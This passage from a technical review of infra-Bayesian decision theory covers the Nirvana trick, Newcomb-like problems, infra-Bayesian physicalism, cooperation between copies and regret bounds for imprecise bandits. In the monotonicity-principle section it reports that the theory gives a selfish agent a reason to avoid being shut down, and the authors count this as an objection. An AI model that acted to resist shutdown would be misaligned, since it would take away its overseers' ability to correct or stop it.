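The tie disappears if the predictor has a small probability of error, such as a 1% chance of doing the opposite of what it intended. If Murphy falsely predicts "always both", B is full 1% of the time. The agent then takes only B, which falsifies the prediction and yields infinite reward. A 1% chance of infinite reward has infinite expected value, so Murphy has to predict correctly. The better policy is now worth \$990,010 and always taking both is worth \$11,000, as in the updateless calculation.

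The same result holds for any probability of error above zero, but not at zero. As the probability shrinks, the value of the better policy under the false prediction stays infinite, then drops to \$1,000 at zero.

The reward must also be large enough to deter Murphy from making false predictions. With a 1% error rate, a finite Nirvana would have to be worth about \$99 million, and with an error rate of one in a million, about \$1 trillion. Kosoy and Appel therefore used infinite reward to cover as many problems as possible. They also considered making Nirvana a reward of 1 on every later step, which fits learning theory better but covers fewer problems. In a repeated game, a false prediction can reduce the agent's reward in that round by at most one unit, while this Nirvana may be worth thousands of units to a patient agent. This version therefore works if the predictions concern the near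 future and their errors have a reasonable chance of being detected.

For an infallible predictor, Kosoy described two remedies on AXRP and called both a little "hacky". One gives branches that never occur an infinitesimal probability, which is enough for an infinite reward to count, but it makes the mathematics much more complicated. The other has the agent explore:

1. The predictor predicts what the agent intends to do with a full box.
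2. A biased coin decides whether the agent will do the opposite of what it intends.
3. The predictor fills B according to the action that should result.

Suppose the agent intends to take only B if it is full, and the predictor wrongly expects it to intend to take both. When the coin reverses the action, the predictor expects the agent to take only B, and so fills B. The agent then sees a full box, and its intention contradicts the prediction, which leads to Nirvana. So Murphy must again predict correctly, and the agent loses only a little by exploring.

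Transparency alone does not cause the failure. Suppose the predictor fills B if and only if the agent would take only B on seeing it empty. An agent with that policy can never see an empty box, because it would then take only B and prove the prediction wrong. It always finds B full, takes both boxes and gets \$1,001,000. The trick works when committing to a bad action in a bad situation prevents that situation, but fails when the agent must give something up in a good situation to make that situation possible.

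Kosoy suggested pseudocausality as a possible condition for a decision problem to be fair. Some condition is necessary, because any theory fails in an environment invented to punish agents for using it. In 2021 she was unsure whether pseudocausality was the right one, but she later leaned towards it. An agent that sees something impossible under a hypothesis has to discard that hypothesis and act on its others. If an agent intends to take both boxes and sees the \$1,000,000 in one of them, it has refuted the hypothesis of an infallible predictor, so that hypothesis can no longer give it a reason to leave \$1,000 behind. Kosoy considered an agent that ignored this "too updateless" and suspected that an impossibility theorem prevents agents from learning such behaviour. A critic replied that he expected learning agents to solve such problems anyway. A learner may fail for the reason Kosoy gave,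 but agents that leave the \$1,000 behind still end up with \$1,000,000.

### How the trick follows from the update rule

Kosoy first introduced Nirvana as an ad hoc device. She and Appel then noticed that they could replace it with an empty credal set, which represents an impossible event. The minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention, so an agent that assumes the worst automatically assigns infinite value to such an event.

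In 2021 Appel reached the same result by comparing third-person hypotheses, which describe the whole world, including what the agent does, with first-person hypotheses, which describe what will happen if the agent acts in a certain way. Updating a third-person hypothesis on the statement "I take this action" converts it into a first-person one.

The infra-Bayesian update needs a value for the branches it rules out. For branches ruled out by an observation, this is the reward the agent would have earned there, which keeps its plans consistent. But once the agent has chosen an action, what would have followed from another no longer matters. For the branches ruled out by that choice, Appel compared two simple values, 0 and 1, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible reward.

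Suppose one distribution gives an action a probability of 0.2, another gives it 0.8, and the action earns 0.5 under both. If the excluded part counts as 0, the values are 0.1 and 0.4, so the worst case comes from the first distribution. If it counts as 1, the values are 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the worst case comes from the second. Appel chose 1 because the distribution that gives the action a higher probability is a better guide to its consequences.

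For Newcomb's problem, the third-person hypothesis contains two possibilities. In the first, the agent takes only B and B is full. In the second, it takes both boxes and B is empty. Let \$1,000,000 count as 0.9 and \$1,000 as 0.0009. Updating on "I take only B" leaves the first possibility at 0.9 and gives the second the value 1, so the worst case is 0.9. Updating on "I take both" gives the first possibility the value 1 and leaves the second at 0.0009, so the worst case is 0.0009. These are the values in the Nirvana table, with 1 in place of infinity, and the update produces them without anyone adding Nirvana by hand. Appel later commented on the post by Diffractor and Vanessa that the Nirvana trick now "pops straight out" of the mathematics.

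As a side effect, the conversion favors actions that the agent considers unlikely. Appel examined this in a known problem for evidential decision theory. An agent can go left for 0.4 or right for 0.5, but a cosmic ray may reverse its choice and leave it with nothing. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left, and thinks it would go right only because of a cosmic ray. An evidential agent therefore avoids the better path. With the conversion, going left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006, and going right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 = 0.999. The agent goes right, but mainly because it considered this unlikely. By the same reasoning, an agent almost certain that it would never launch nuclear weapons would have a reason to launch them.

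Appel answered that an agent should have Knightian uncertainty about its own choices. Its hypothesis should contain one distribution in which it chooses left and another in which it chooses right, each with a 0.1% chance that a cosmic ray reverses the choice. The worst cases are then 0.4006 for left and 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005 for right, so the agent goes right because that path is better. The conversion gives sensible results only if, for each action, some distribution makes that action likely.

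### How much of updateless decision theory this captures

Kosoy's claim that she and Appel were the first to define updateless decision theory fully has a theorem behind it. Let S be a set of environments that may respond to the agent's whole policy. Kosoy and Appel proved that one can turn S into an infra-Bayesian hypothesis whose best policy is the one that maximizes

> min over e in S of V(π, e).

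If S contains a single environment, this is the updateless choice. The theorem allows acausal hypotheses, so it also covers transparent Newcomb with an infallible predictor. In that case, one specifies the correct outcome for each policy instead of using ordinary environments.

The theorem requires that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on the present. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, the theorem covers a predictor that fills box B if it expects the agent to take only B in each of the next 100 rounds. If the predictor instead required this in every future round, a change to the policy in the millionth round would affect the first, and the theorem would not apply.

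The definition covers how to choose a policy and keep to it after an observation, so Kosoy and Appel made updateless choice precise for an agent that already has a suitable hypothesis. It does not settle the older question of how the weight M(f, E) in McAllister's formula follows from the programs involved. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis specifies how outcomes depend on the policy, and the agent must either start with the right hypothesis or learn which one is true.

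### Does the trick only return the answer put into it?

One critic called Nirvana an artificial intervention. He asked why, if the aim is to ignore cases in which the predictor is wrong, they aren't just crossed out instead of being given infinite value and then ignored. He thought the trick's results just reflected what its users had built into it. He took its failure in transparent Newcomb as evidence that it does not solve the problem of counterfactuals.

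Kosoy replied that a suitable formalism does not need Nirvana, because the forbidden transitions can have no possible outcome. This answers the complaint about artificiality, but the hypothesis still contains the assumption that the predictor is right. Her main reply was that Newcomb-like problems matter because they show where standard theories of agency fail, and that the test should involve agents that learn. Classical reinforcement learners fail to reach the best reward in some repeated Newcomb-like games, but an infra-Bayesian learner reaches it if the game is pseudocausal.

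For a single game with known rules, the critic is right that crossing out the impossible cases gives the same answer. The Nirvana trick is useful when the agent doesn't know the rules. "The predictor is always right" is then one hypothesis among others, and the agent can refute it by taking both boxes and finding B full without reaching Nirvana.

Another reader objected that the procedure looks just like evidential decision theory with zero probability for worlds in which Omega errs. This is correct for Newcomb's problem, but the two differ in counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail. If any false prediction leads to Nirvana, the infra-Bayesian agent pays in counterfactual mugging and refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, as updateless decision theory recommends, while an evidential agent does the opposite in both.

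The trick also works without pessimism. An agent that assumed the best case would make the same choice in Newcomb's problem if a false prediction led to infinite punishment. Kosoy preferred assuming the worst case because, unlike assuming the best case, it gives a guarantee in any environment that satisfies the hypothesis.

### Learning the rules of the game

Appel admitted in 2020 that working through these puzzles with the right hypothesis already given was in a sense cheating. The more interesting question was whether an agent could learn the rules from repeated play.

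A small example shows that it sometimes can. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly, sees what was in B after each round, and has two hypotheses. Under the first, the predictor is always right, and the best policy guarantees \$1,000,000 per round. Under the second, B may be full or empty for any reason, and the agent can guarantee only \$1,000 per round, by taking both boxes. Suppose it takes only B until B turns out to be empty, then takes both boxes in every later round. If the predictor is always right, B is never empty and the agent loses nothing. Under the second hypothesis, it loses at most \$1,000 in total relative to the guarantee, in the first round when B is empty. Average regret goes to zero under both hypotheses, so the class is learnable.

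More generally, Kosoy told Filan that if a finite pseudocausal problem repeats and the agent's prior includes the right hypothesis, the agent converges to the updateless payoff. This claim was about the limit, and in 2021 she and Appel had proved explicit regret bounds only for toy settings.

A commenter suggested that the approach considers only the statistics of an environment and not how it works inside. An agent could learn by trying every policy and keeping the best, but it would soon have too many to try. Two possible actions in each of 20 situations give 2²⁰ policies, or about a million. Kosoy expected infra-Bayesian agents to need far less experience, because their hypotheses describe the structure of the game and one observation can count for or against many policies.

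Learning does not fix the failure in transparent Newcomb. Suppose the game repeats with an infallible predictor and the agent uses the environments with Nirvana as its hypothesis. Always taking both boxes earns \$1,000 per round, which is the most the hypothesis guarantees, so this policy has zero regret. The agent can therefore keep taking both boxes forever, even though a policy of taking only B when it is full would earn \$1,000,000 per round.

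## Reasoning about computations and copies of oneself, 2021–2023

The infra-Bayesian hypotheses of 2020 describe what an agent will observe under each policy it could follow. They do not represent the program the agent runs, copies of that program, or mathematical facts the agent has not yet worked out. All three matter in the original problems, because a predictor may run a copy of the agent, and a successor is a program whose outputs its builder cannot foresee. Starting in 2021, Kosoy and Appel included computations in the agent's hypotheses.

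### Describing a world that contains the agent

The laws of physics describe particles and fields, so an agent whose hypotheses concern its own observations, such as the pixels of its camera, also needs "bridge rules" that specify where it is in the universe and how the state of the universe determines what it sees. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, argue that this distorts the agent's reasoning. For example, an agent that prefers short hypotheses takes seriously the idea that throwing a towel over its camera will double a constant of nature, because "if every pixel goes black, the constant doubles" is a short addition to a hypothesis about pixels. In the language of physics the same addition is very long, because it has to single out one camera from all the matter in the universe. Such an agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it cannot count the fact that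 evolution explains its existence as evidence for the theory of evolution.

Kosoy and Appel argue that the bits needed to specify bridge rules may hurt an agent that has to act far more than one that only predicts. The number of bits is limited, and Solomonoff's predictor needs only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes to match any thousand-bit rival. But an agent whose reward depends on entering a password of n binary digits needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts, or about a billion for 30 digits. Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved better regret bounds for their own alternative.

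That alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, describes the world from outside. Each hypothesis describes both the physical state x, which is the whole history of the universe in whatever terms the hypothesis uses, and the computational universe y, which assigns an output to every program on a fixed list. The agent does not know which assignment is correct. A hypothesis is a set of distributions over pairs (y, x), so it can leave a program's output to Knightian uncertainty and still link that output to physics, for instance by requiring the number on a computer's screen to equal it.

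### Which programs the world runs

In the theory, one decides whether the world runs a program by comparing what the world would be like if the program's output were 0 with what it would be like if the output were 1. Suppose a machine tests whether a certain large number is prime. With probability 0.7 it works and lights a green lamp for yes (output 1) or a blue lamp for no (output 0). Otherwise it breaks down and lights neither lamp.

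| | Green | Blue | Dark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If the output is 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| If the output is 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Write φ₁ and φ₀ for the two rows. The distance between them is

> d = ½ · Σₓ |φ₁(x) − φ₀(x)| = ½ · (0.7 + 0.7 + 0) = 0.7.

Kosoy and Appel prove that the theory allows a probability of at most 1 − d, here 0.3, that the program is not running. The world would certainly run the program if the rows had no state in common, but nothing would show that it does if the rows were identical.

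The general method, the bridge transform, attaches to each pair (y, x) a set α, which contains the computational universes that the physical facts leave open. In the example, α = {0, 1} means that the physical facts do not settle the output, so the program has not run, and α = {1} means that they settle it. A distribution over triples (y, α, x) is admissible if it meets two conditions:

1. y always belongs to α.
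2. Take any rule that replaces each y with some y′. Apply it, delete the cases in which y′ is not in α, and then ignore α. The original hypothesis must allow what remains.

(Deleting cases can leave probabilities that add up to less than 1. The theory permits this, and a hypothesis that allows a distribution also allows any smaller version of it.)

If the lamp is green, α cannot be {0, 1}, because replacing the output 1 with 0 would give a green lamp with output 0, which the hypothesis excludes. The program has therefore run. If the machine is dark, the same replacement does not conflict with the hypothesis, so α can be {0, 1}.

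The method depends on Knightian uncertainty. A Bayesian hypothesis contains only one distribution, so a replacement almost always produces something the hypothesis does not allow. The transform would then imply, more or less, that every program is always running.

The agent uses the same test to find itself in the world. It knows its own source code, so it can check whether the world would look different depending on which hand its program lifts on seeing a red room. If so, the world runs the agent's program with that input, and the hypothesis predicts, without a separate bridge rule, that the agent will see a red room.

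The test does not count the copies of the agent that see the room. When Filan asked about this in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy replied that the number of copies is not well defined. Two servers in separate rooms seem to run two copies, but it is unclear whether a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors runs one copy or two.

### Which copies the agent answers for

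A physicalist agent evaluates a policy by considering only the possibilities in which its program follows that policy and taking the highest expected loss among them. (Kosoy and Appel use losses instead of rewards.) Under updateless decision theory, the program would have to follow the policy on every possible input, including in a simulation of the agent with invented memories. Kosoy and Appel require this only where the world has also run the program on every earlier stage of the same history, and the program produced the actions that the history records. An agent that also had to account for copies with false memories could not rely on its own memories, and they argue that no guarantee about learning is possible without trusted memories.

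This changes the result for the transparent Newcomb problem, where the Nirvana trick fails. Kosoy wrote that in a straightforward repeated version, a physicalist agent takes only box B when B is full. The constraint covers what the agent's program would do if it saw a full box, even when the box is empty, so Murphy can no longer use a false prediction about that case.

The agent still departs from updateless theory in some problems. In one example, the agent presses button A or B and then plays Newcomb's problem, and the predictor fills the box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. An updateless agent takes one box, but a physicalist agent might take both, because it does not regard the version of itself that pressed the other button as itself and so considers that version's choice unpredictable.

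### The monotonicity problem

When the machine in the example stays dark, α = {1} is also admissible. Replacing the output with 0 removes the case, and what remains cannot conflict with the hypothesis. The bridge transform can therefore show that a program runs, but never that it does not. Kosoy and Appel accepted this limit because a more detailed description of the world may always reveal further computations, perhaps in structures smaller than any known particle.

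Suppose the agent can leave the machine plugged in or unplug it. The worst cases are:

| | Highest probability that the program does not run | Highest probability that it runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plugged in | 0.3 | 1 |
| Unplugged | 1 | 1 |

An agent that wants the program to run has a reason to leave the machine plugged in. But if the program simulates a person in pain and the agent wants to prevent this, unplugging the machine doesn't change the worst case. Preferences against a program running have no effect, so the theory might as well require that the agent's loss never rises when the world runs more programs. Kosoy and Appel call this requirement the monotonicity principle.

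For a selfish agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, the principle requires

> L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both).

Death is then the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of the agent never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel point out that this gives a selfish agent a reason to avoid being shut down. It also conflicts with human preferences, since people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing.

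They considered four responses, starting with the one they found most plausible. The first is that perfect physicalists may obey the principle while humans, who are not perfect physicalists, do not. The second is that the formalism may be wrong. The third is that people who prefer death to some lives may be giving weight to an afterlife, since an agent can never be certain that death is the end. The fourth is to accept the principle despite its strangeness. A year later Kosoy still considered the principle the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

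*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* presents a repair she found later. Its "conservative" bridge transform starts only from the admissible distributions in which the sets α are as large as possible, so that no program runs without a physical reason. The program then counts as not running if the machine is unplugged, so an agent that wants to prevent the simulation has a reason to unplug it.

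The repair has the drawback that a more informative hypothesis can introduce a new possibility, which never happens under the original transform. For example, suppose a world has a single physical state and a program whose output is 1 or 2. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the conservative transform gives α = {1, 2}, so the program does not run. If the agent's hypothesis specifies that the output is 1, the transform gives α = {1}, so the program runs, even though nothing physical is different. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning.

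Other objections arise because a physicalist agent's loss depends only on which computations run and what they output. Filan described one world that runs on quantum mechanics and contains a simulation of a classical world, and another that runs on classical mechanics and contains a simulation of a quantum world. A physicalist agent cannot prefer one to the other. Kosoy agreed, and suggested that one could find this liberating, since the agent no longer has to decide what distinguishes a real thing from a simulated one. A commenter asked why the hypotheses include physical states at all if the loss ignores them. Kosoy answered that the states determine which hypotheses count as simple, though she conceded that a reformulation might do without them.

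These replies defend the theory's account of what exists and what an agent can value, but they do not show that a physicalist agent learns anything. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel had proved no bounds on the agent's loss. She expected simple bounds to hold, so that an agent able to learn which universe it is in from a harmless experiment would do about as well as if it had known from the start. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* still calls the missing link to learning theory the biggest gap, because nobody had defined regret for physicalist agents in a way that makes learning possible.

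### Learning what programs do

An agent can have beliefs about computations without physicalism. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy describes metacognitive agents, which have the usual actions and observations as well as an internal interface that lets them run any program and see its output. They learn about computations in much the same way as they learn about the outside world.

This turns uncertainty about mathematics into an ordinary learning problem. An unknown digit of π is the output of a program the agent has not run, and running it is an action that takes time and yields an observation. The agent can also hold a short hypothesis such as "the world behaves as program P computes" without being able to work out everything P implies. It may then have an exact description of the world and be uncertain only about computations. The computational part of the problem is still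 non-realizable, because no program can compute the outputs of all programs.

The approach partly addresses the problem of traps. Kosoy assumes that running most programs does no irreversible harm, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations by trial and error, then use them to plan in a world where errors are fatal. In the two-button example, if the agent knows that program P determines which button is the trap, it can run P before pressing either button. If it instead has two candidate programs and gives each a probability of one half, it can run both to learn what each implies, but it still has to guess which one describes the world.

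Kosoy compares this with logical induction, the market-based method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and finds that logical induction leaves four questions open:

- How well will the agent achieve its goals? The guarantee covers only its beliefs.
- How fast does it learn? The guarantee has no useful rates, and the learner waits for a fixed sequence of theorems when it could choose which programs to run.
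- Can the method run with realistic computing power?
- How can the learner use what it has learned to improve its own way of learning?

In 2023 these were still goals for metacognitive agents, though Kosoy had a starting point for the second. There are known methods for identifying a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, by running it on chosen inputs and getting a counterexample to each wrong description proposed. The number of such queries grows only as a power of the number of states. A metacognitive agent can run programs, and each wrong prediction of an output is a counterexample, so the number of its mistakes has a similar limit. But most programs that matter to an agent, including a capable successor, are not small automata.

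Planning remains hard even when learning succeeds. If the world may contain traps, finding the policy with the highest expected value under the agent's prior is NP-hard, even for a few simple hypotheses. Kosoy therefore proposed to ask how close an efficient algorithm can come to the optimal policy π*, measured from a baseline policy π₀:

> [V(π) − V(π₀)] / [V(π*) − V(π₀)].

For many other NP-hard problems, theorists had conjectured the best achievable ratio, sometimes based on the Unique Games Conjecture, which was still open in 2023. OpenAI released a proof of that conjecture in October 2026 (Scott Aaronson, "The Mathocalypse", October 2026). Limits derived from the conjecture now depend only on the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithm. In 2023 Kosoy thought it conceivable that researchers could prove a result of the same form for planning under a prior.

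### Cooperating with exact copies

If two deterministic copies of an agent play a symmetric game repeatedly, each observes that the other always makes the same move. Even a simple learner then settles on the best outcome the two can reach by acting alike, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual cooperation.

If the players have different roles, the copies may have to act differently, so matching actions is not enough. Kosoy proposes the clone law, a hypothesis under which the agent treats its copies as a Newcomb predictor that knows its policy. Murphy must predict what the agent would do in each role before chance assigns the roles. A false prediction about either role can then be detected, which makes the hypothesis pseudocausal.

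Suppose one copy can give up 1 in each round so that the other gains 5. The copies learn their roles at the start and keep them. If each role has a probability of 1/2, a policy of giving is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 per round and refusing is worth 0, so the copy that can give does so, although it never gets anything back. If the probability of being the copy that can give is p, giving is the better policy only when 5(1 − p) exceeds p, so p must be below 5/6.

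The agent cannot learn p because it only sees the role it has. The value of p must therefore come from its prior, which determines how the copies share the gains. Kosoy describes this as a notion of fairness. Nesov's commenters found the same dependence on initial probabilities in counterfactual mugging.

Cooperation by proof, which relies on Löb's theorem, has different strengths.

| | Cooperation by proof | Clone law |
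| --- | --- | --- |
| Partners | different programs that can read each other's code | exact copies |
| Grounds for cooperating | a proof that the other cooperates | a hypothesis that the other has the same policy |
| If the other defects | the agent defects, provided its system proves only truths | the agent may lose some rounds before it rejects the hypothesis |
| Different roles | the rule does not say how to share the gains | the prior over roles determines the shares |

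The clone law removes the need for proofs but restricts cooperation to a much narrower set of partners. Kosoy hoped to extend it to agents with different goals by having each agent read a description of its goal when it starts, so that one policy covers every possible goal. For agents with different priors, she hoped to show that similar priors lead to similar policies and nearly efficient cooperation. Even for exact copies, the hypothesis has to track a prediction of the agent's whole relevant policy, which no model with finitely many states can do. Finding classes of such hypotheses that an agent can learn efficiently was an open problem.

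For agents that are not copies of each other, only two-player zero-sum games are straightforward. Each player can treat the other as Murphy, and two infra-Bayesian learners with access to random numbers converge to a Nash equilibrium if their hypothesis classes cover the game.

Kosoy also conjectured that cooperation could arise from slightly imperfect choice. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, always defecting is a Nash equilibrium, but tit-for-tat does almost as well against a constant defector, since it loses only the first round. Players who choose strategies with similar payoffs about equally often will therefore sometimes play tit-for-tat. Against such a mixture, tit-for-tat earns much more than constant defection, so constant defection is no longer stable. Kosoy conjectured that such players reach efficient outcomes in every repeated game if their strategies are finite-state machines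 with enough states.

### Where successors appear in the 2023 agenda

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* organizes its theoretical work around five key problems. None of them is about tiling or trust in a successor, but parts of both topics appear under other names.

| Key problem | Related part of the original questions |
| --- | --- |
| Limited computing resources | how an agent can improve its own reasoning |
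| Guarantees for each environment, despite traps, non-realizability and other agents | irreversible mistakes, predictors, smarter agents and copies |
| Goals that concern more than the agent's observations | whether an agent and its successor have the same goal |
| The agent's privileged place in its own hypotheses | agents that the world can create, alter or destroy |
| Recognizing which systems are agents and what they want | whether a given program pursues a given goal |

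The third problem is the most relevant to preserving goals. If reward depends on an agent's observations, an agent and a successor with different sensors have reward functions over different things, and it is unclear what it would mean for those functions to be the same. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* can define shared goals as equal loss functions, because all physicalist agents have loss functions over the same domain: which computations run and what they output. This makes it easier to state the requirement that a successor preserve the agent's goals, but not easier to meet it. It also does not help a selfish agent, whose loss function refers to its own source code. If such an agent replaces its program with a different one, the original may no longer run, which counts as death.

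In the agenda, self-improvement is a benefit of metacognition because an agent that learns about computations may find a better learning algorithm for itself. Kosoy told Filan that an agent that can handle non-realizability and reason about computations can also, in some sense, reason about building an agent smarter than itself. Kosoy also said that a first study of this question does not need physicalism.

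Such an agent can at least represent the problem, since the successor is a program and the agent can hold partial hypotheses about its outputs. But the agenda contains no theorem about when those hypotheses justify handing over control. The agent tests them mainly by running programs, which assumes that most programs do no lasting harm while they run. That assumption is especially risky for a successor more intelligent than its builder.

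## Explicit regret rates and a first implementation, 2024–2026

The infra-Bayesian theory of 2020 established that many classes of laws are learnable, but mostly without giving a rate. From 2024, Kosoy and her co-authors proved explicit rates, starting with bandits. In 2026, Aryal and colleagues built and ran an infra-Bayesian learning agent.

### Bandits with sets of distributions

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, attached a credal set to every arm of a bandit. In each round the agent picks an arm, Murphy picks a distribution from that arm's credal set, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. The agent knows which hypotheses are possible, but not which one is true. Murphy may choose differently every time and take the whole history into account. Over N rounds,

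> regret = N · (best reward per round that the true hypothesis guarantees) − (total expected reward in the worst case).

This regret is a total, so the average loss per round vanishes if regret grows more slowly than N.

Kosoy's motivating example is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. The total number of trips from a residential area to the beach or the cinema has a fixed average, but the split between the two depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. Standard bandit theories do not fit this case because they assume either that each arm has a fixed average reward or, with infinitely many arms, that the reward varies smoothly from one arm to the next.

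A smaller example from the same work shows why learning is possible. An outcome is 0, 1 or 2, and only outcome 2 earns a reward, of 1. The distributions over these outcomes form a triangle with one outcome at each corner. The agent picks an angle x, and Murphy then chooses any distribution on the line through the triangle's centre at angle x + θ, where θ is an unknown offset. If the line is parallel to the side joining 0 and 1, outcome 2 has a probability of 1/3 everywhere on it. On any other line, Murphy can make outcome 2 less likely. An agent that knows θ can therefore guarantee an expected reward of 1/3, which is the best possible guarantee. If the agent doesn't know θ, Murphy can hide it only by always choosing the centre, which lies on every line and also gives outcome 2 a probability of 1/3. Murphy therefore can't push the expected reward below 1/3 without revealing something about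 θ.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (for "imprecise upper confidence bound"), exploits this:

1. Keep a set of hypotheses that the evidence has not ruled out. At the start it contains all of them.
2. Find the hypothesis in the set that guarantees the highest reward, and play its best arm.
3. Repeat that arm and average the outcomes, until the average is precise enough to cut the set to a small fraction of its width in some direction.
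4. Discard the hypotheses that fit the average badly, and return to step 2.

The algorithm values each hypothesis pessimistically, by its worst case, but chooses among hypotheses optimistically. If the rewards fall short of the chosen hypothesis's value, the outcomes conflict with that hypothesis and the set of hypotheses shrinks. Each cut removes at least 13% of the set's volume, so there cannot be many high-regret cycles before the set is too thin to cause much more regret.

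### What the rate depends on

The bound applies when each credal set contains all distributions whose average outcome satisfies certain linear equations, as the points on a line do. Writing Õ for a bound that leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, Kosoy proved that

> regret ≤ Õ((R/S) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C).

| Parameter | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| D_Z | the number of dimensions of the space of hypotheses |
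| D_W | the number of independent equations in each hypothesis |
| R | how much an error in the average outcome can grow when the agent translates it into an error about the hypothesis |
| S | the sine of the smallest angle at which a credal set meets the edge of the space of outcomes |
| C | the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward |

If S is close to zero, a credal set almost runs along the edge, and a tiny error in its equations can move it a long way. The number of arms does not appear in the regret bound, because the algorithm only plays arms that are best under some hypothesis.

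Kosoy also showed that some of these parameters are unavoidable. Any bound of this form that grows as √N must also grow at least as fast as D_Z, roughly 1/√S, and the cube root of R. The algorithm's bound is worse in all three, and it is unknown whether D_W has to appear.

The restriction to equations also matters. For one family of hypotheses that approaches a set of inequalities in D dimensions, every learner has regret of order N^((D−3)/(D−1)) in the limit. This is N^0.8 for D = 11 and N^0.98 for D = 101, which is hardly better than learning nothing. "The left arm pays with probability at least 0.6" is also an inequality. This is not a problem when there are only a few arms, because older algorithms for adversarial bandits cover that case, but a partial hypothesis can be simple to state and still very slow to learn.

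A much better rate is possible when wrong hypotheses are easy to expose. Suppose one hypothesis promises at least as much as the true one, but its favourite arm is not the best arm in truth. The class has a gap g if, in every such case, the outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for that arm are at least g apart. Then

> regret ≤ Õ((R²/S²) · D_W^(5/3) · D_Z⁴ · (ln N)/g + D_Z² · C).

When N rises from 10,000 to 100 million, √N grows a hundredfold, while ln N only doubles. The triangle has no gap because all its lines meet at the centre. Some repeated zero-sum games with unknown payoffs have a gap, and the previous bounds for these games grew as √N. However, the logarithmic bound has a large coefficient. For two players with two moves each, (ln N)/g is multiplied by about 2,600, not counting constant factors.

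### How hard is a class to learn?

The bound for IUCB covers one family of hypotheses. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) renamed imprecise bandits "robust" and looked for a quantity that measures the difficulty of any class of hypotheses. They started from the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary hypotheses, which assign a single distribution to each action.

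Suppose an agent estimates that both arms of a bandit pay 0.5, while a rival hypothesis puts the right arm at 0.9. An agent that only pulls left cannot tell the two apart, and it loses 0.4 per round if the rival is true. If it sometimes pulls right, it either earns more or learns that the rival is false. The coefficient measures the best available compromise. Let M̄ be the current estimate, p the probabilities with which the agent chooses actions, and f_M(a) the expected reward of action a under hypothesis M. Then

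> dec_ε(M̄) = min over p of max over M of [max f_M − E_{a∼p} f_M(a)],

where M ranges over the hypotheses that satisfy E_{a∼p} D²(M̄(a), M(a)) ≤ ε². D is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. In words, the agent picks p to keep its regret low under every hypothesis that its own actions would not distinguish from its estimate.

Appel and Kosoy made three changes so that M could assign a credal set to each action.

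- The distance became one-sided. The distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ is the largest distance from any member of Ψ to its nearest member of Φ. It is zero if Φ contains Ψ, because Φ then allows everything that Ψ does. An estimate that the arm pays 0.8 is thus at distance zero from the hypothesis that it pays at least 0.7.
- The expected reward of the agent's actions comes from the estimate. A hypothesis gives only a lowest value, and the actual reward may be higher.
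- The cut-off became gradual. A hypothesis whose squared distance is twice the limit still counts, with half its weight.

The agent then proceeds in rounds. An estimator supplies M̄, the agent finds the p that minimizes the coefficient, and it draws an action from p. Over T rounds,

> regret ≤ 2T · dec_ε + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here dec_ε is the coefficient for the least favourable estimate, β bounds the estimator's total error, α bounds the total amount by which it overestimates reward, and δ is the chance that these bounds fail. A small β implies a small α for ordinary hypotheses, but not for credal sets. For example, the true hypothesis might be that an arm's reward is at least 0.7. If the actual reward is 0.8 and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9, its predictions never conflict with the hypothesis, but the agent overestimates the reward by 0.1 in every round.

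To control both quantities, Appel and Kosoy built the estimator as a betting market, partly following logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits when the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts contradict it. Another bettor, the pessimist, profits when the market overestimates rewards. The forecasts keep the bettors' total wealth constant whatever happens, so no bettor can profit indefinitely. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the total error β over all rounds is at most about 12, and α grows only as √T.

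The result is close to a criterion for learnability, which here means that regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. A class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a good enough estimator exists. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class.

For Kosoy's bandits of 2024, the new method reduces the factor D_Z² to D_Z, which matches the classical theory. It also covers episodic reinforcement learning, if one treats the agent's whole policy for an episode as a single action. With finitely many states and a limit on the expected reward per episode, the regret bound grows as √T, where T is the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). After a million episodes, the two bounds are 1,000 and 10,000, leaving aside their other factors.

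Comparing the agent with the best guarantee is essential here. Researchers usually compare a learner in an adversarial environment with the best fixed policy in hindsight, but for some of these decision processes every learner's regret by that measure grows exponentially with episode length.

### Hypotheses without probabilities

A related paper leaves out probabilities altogether. In Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, a hypothesis h lists the observations that are possible in each situation x. The laws of physics, for instance, limit where a car can be a second from now, but the driver decides among the remaining possibilities. The learner also predicts a set, α, and its prediction is correct if the actual observation y satisfies

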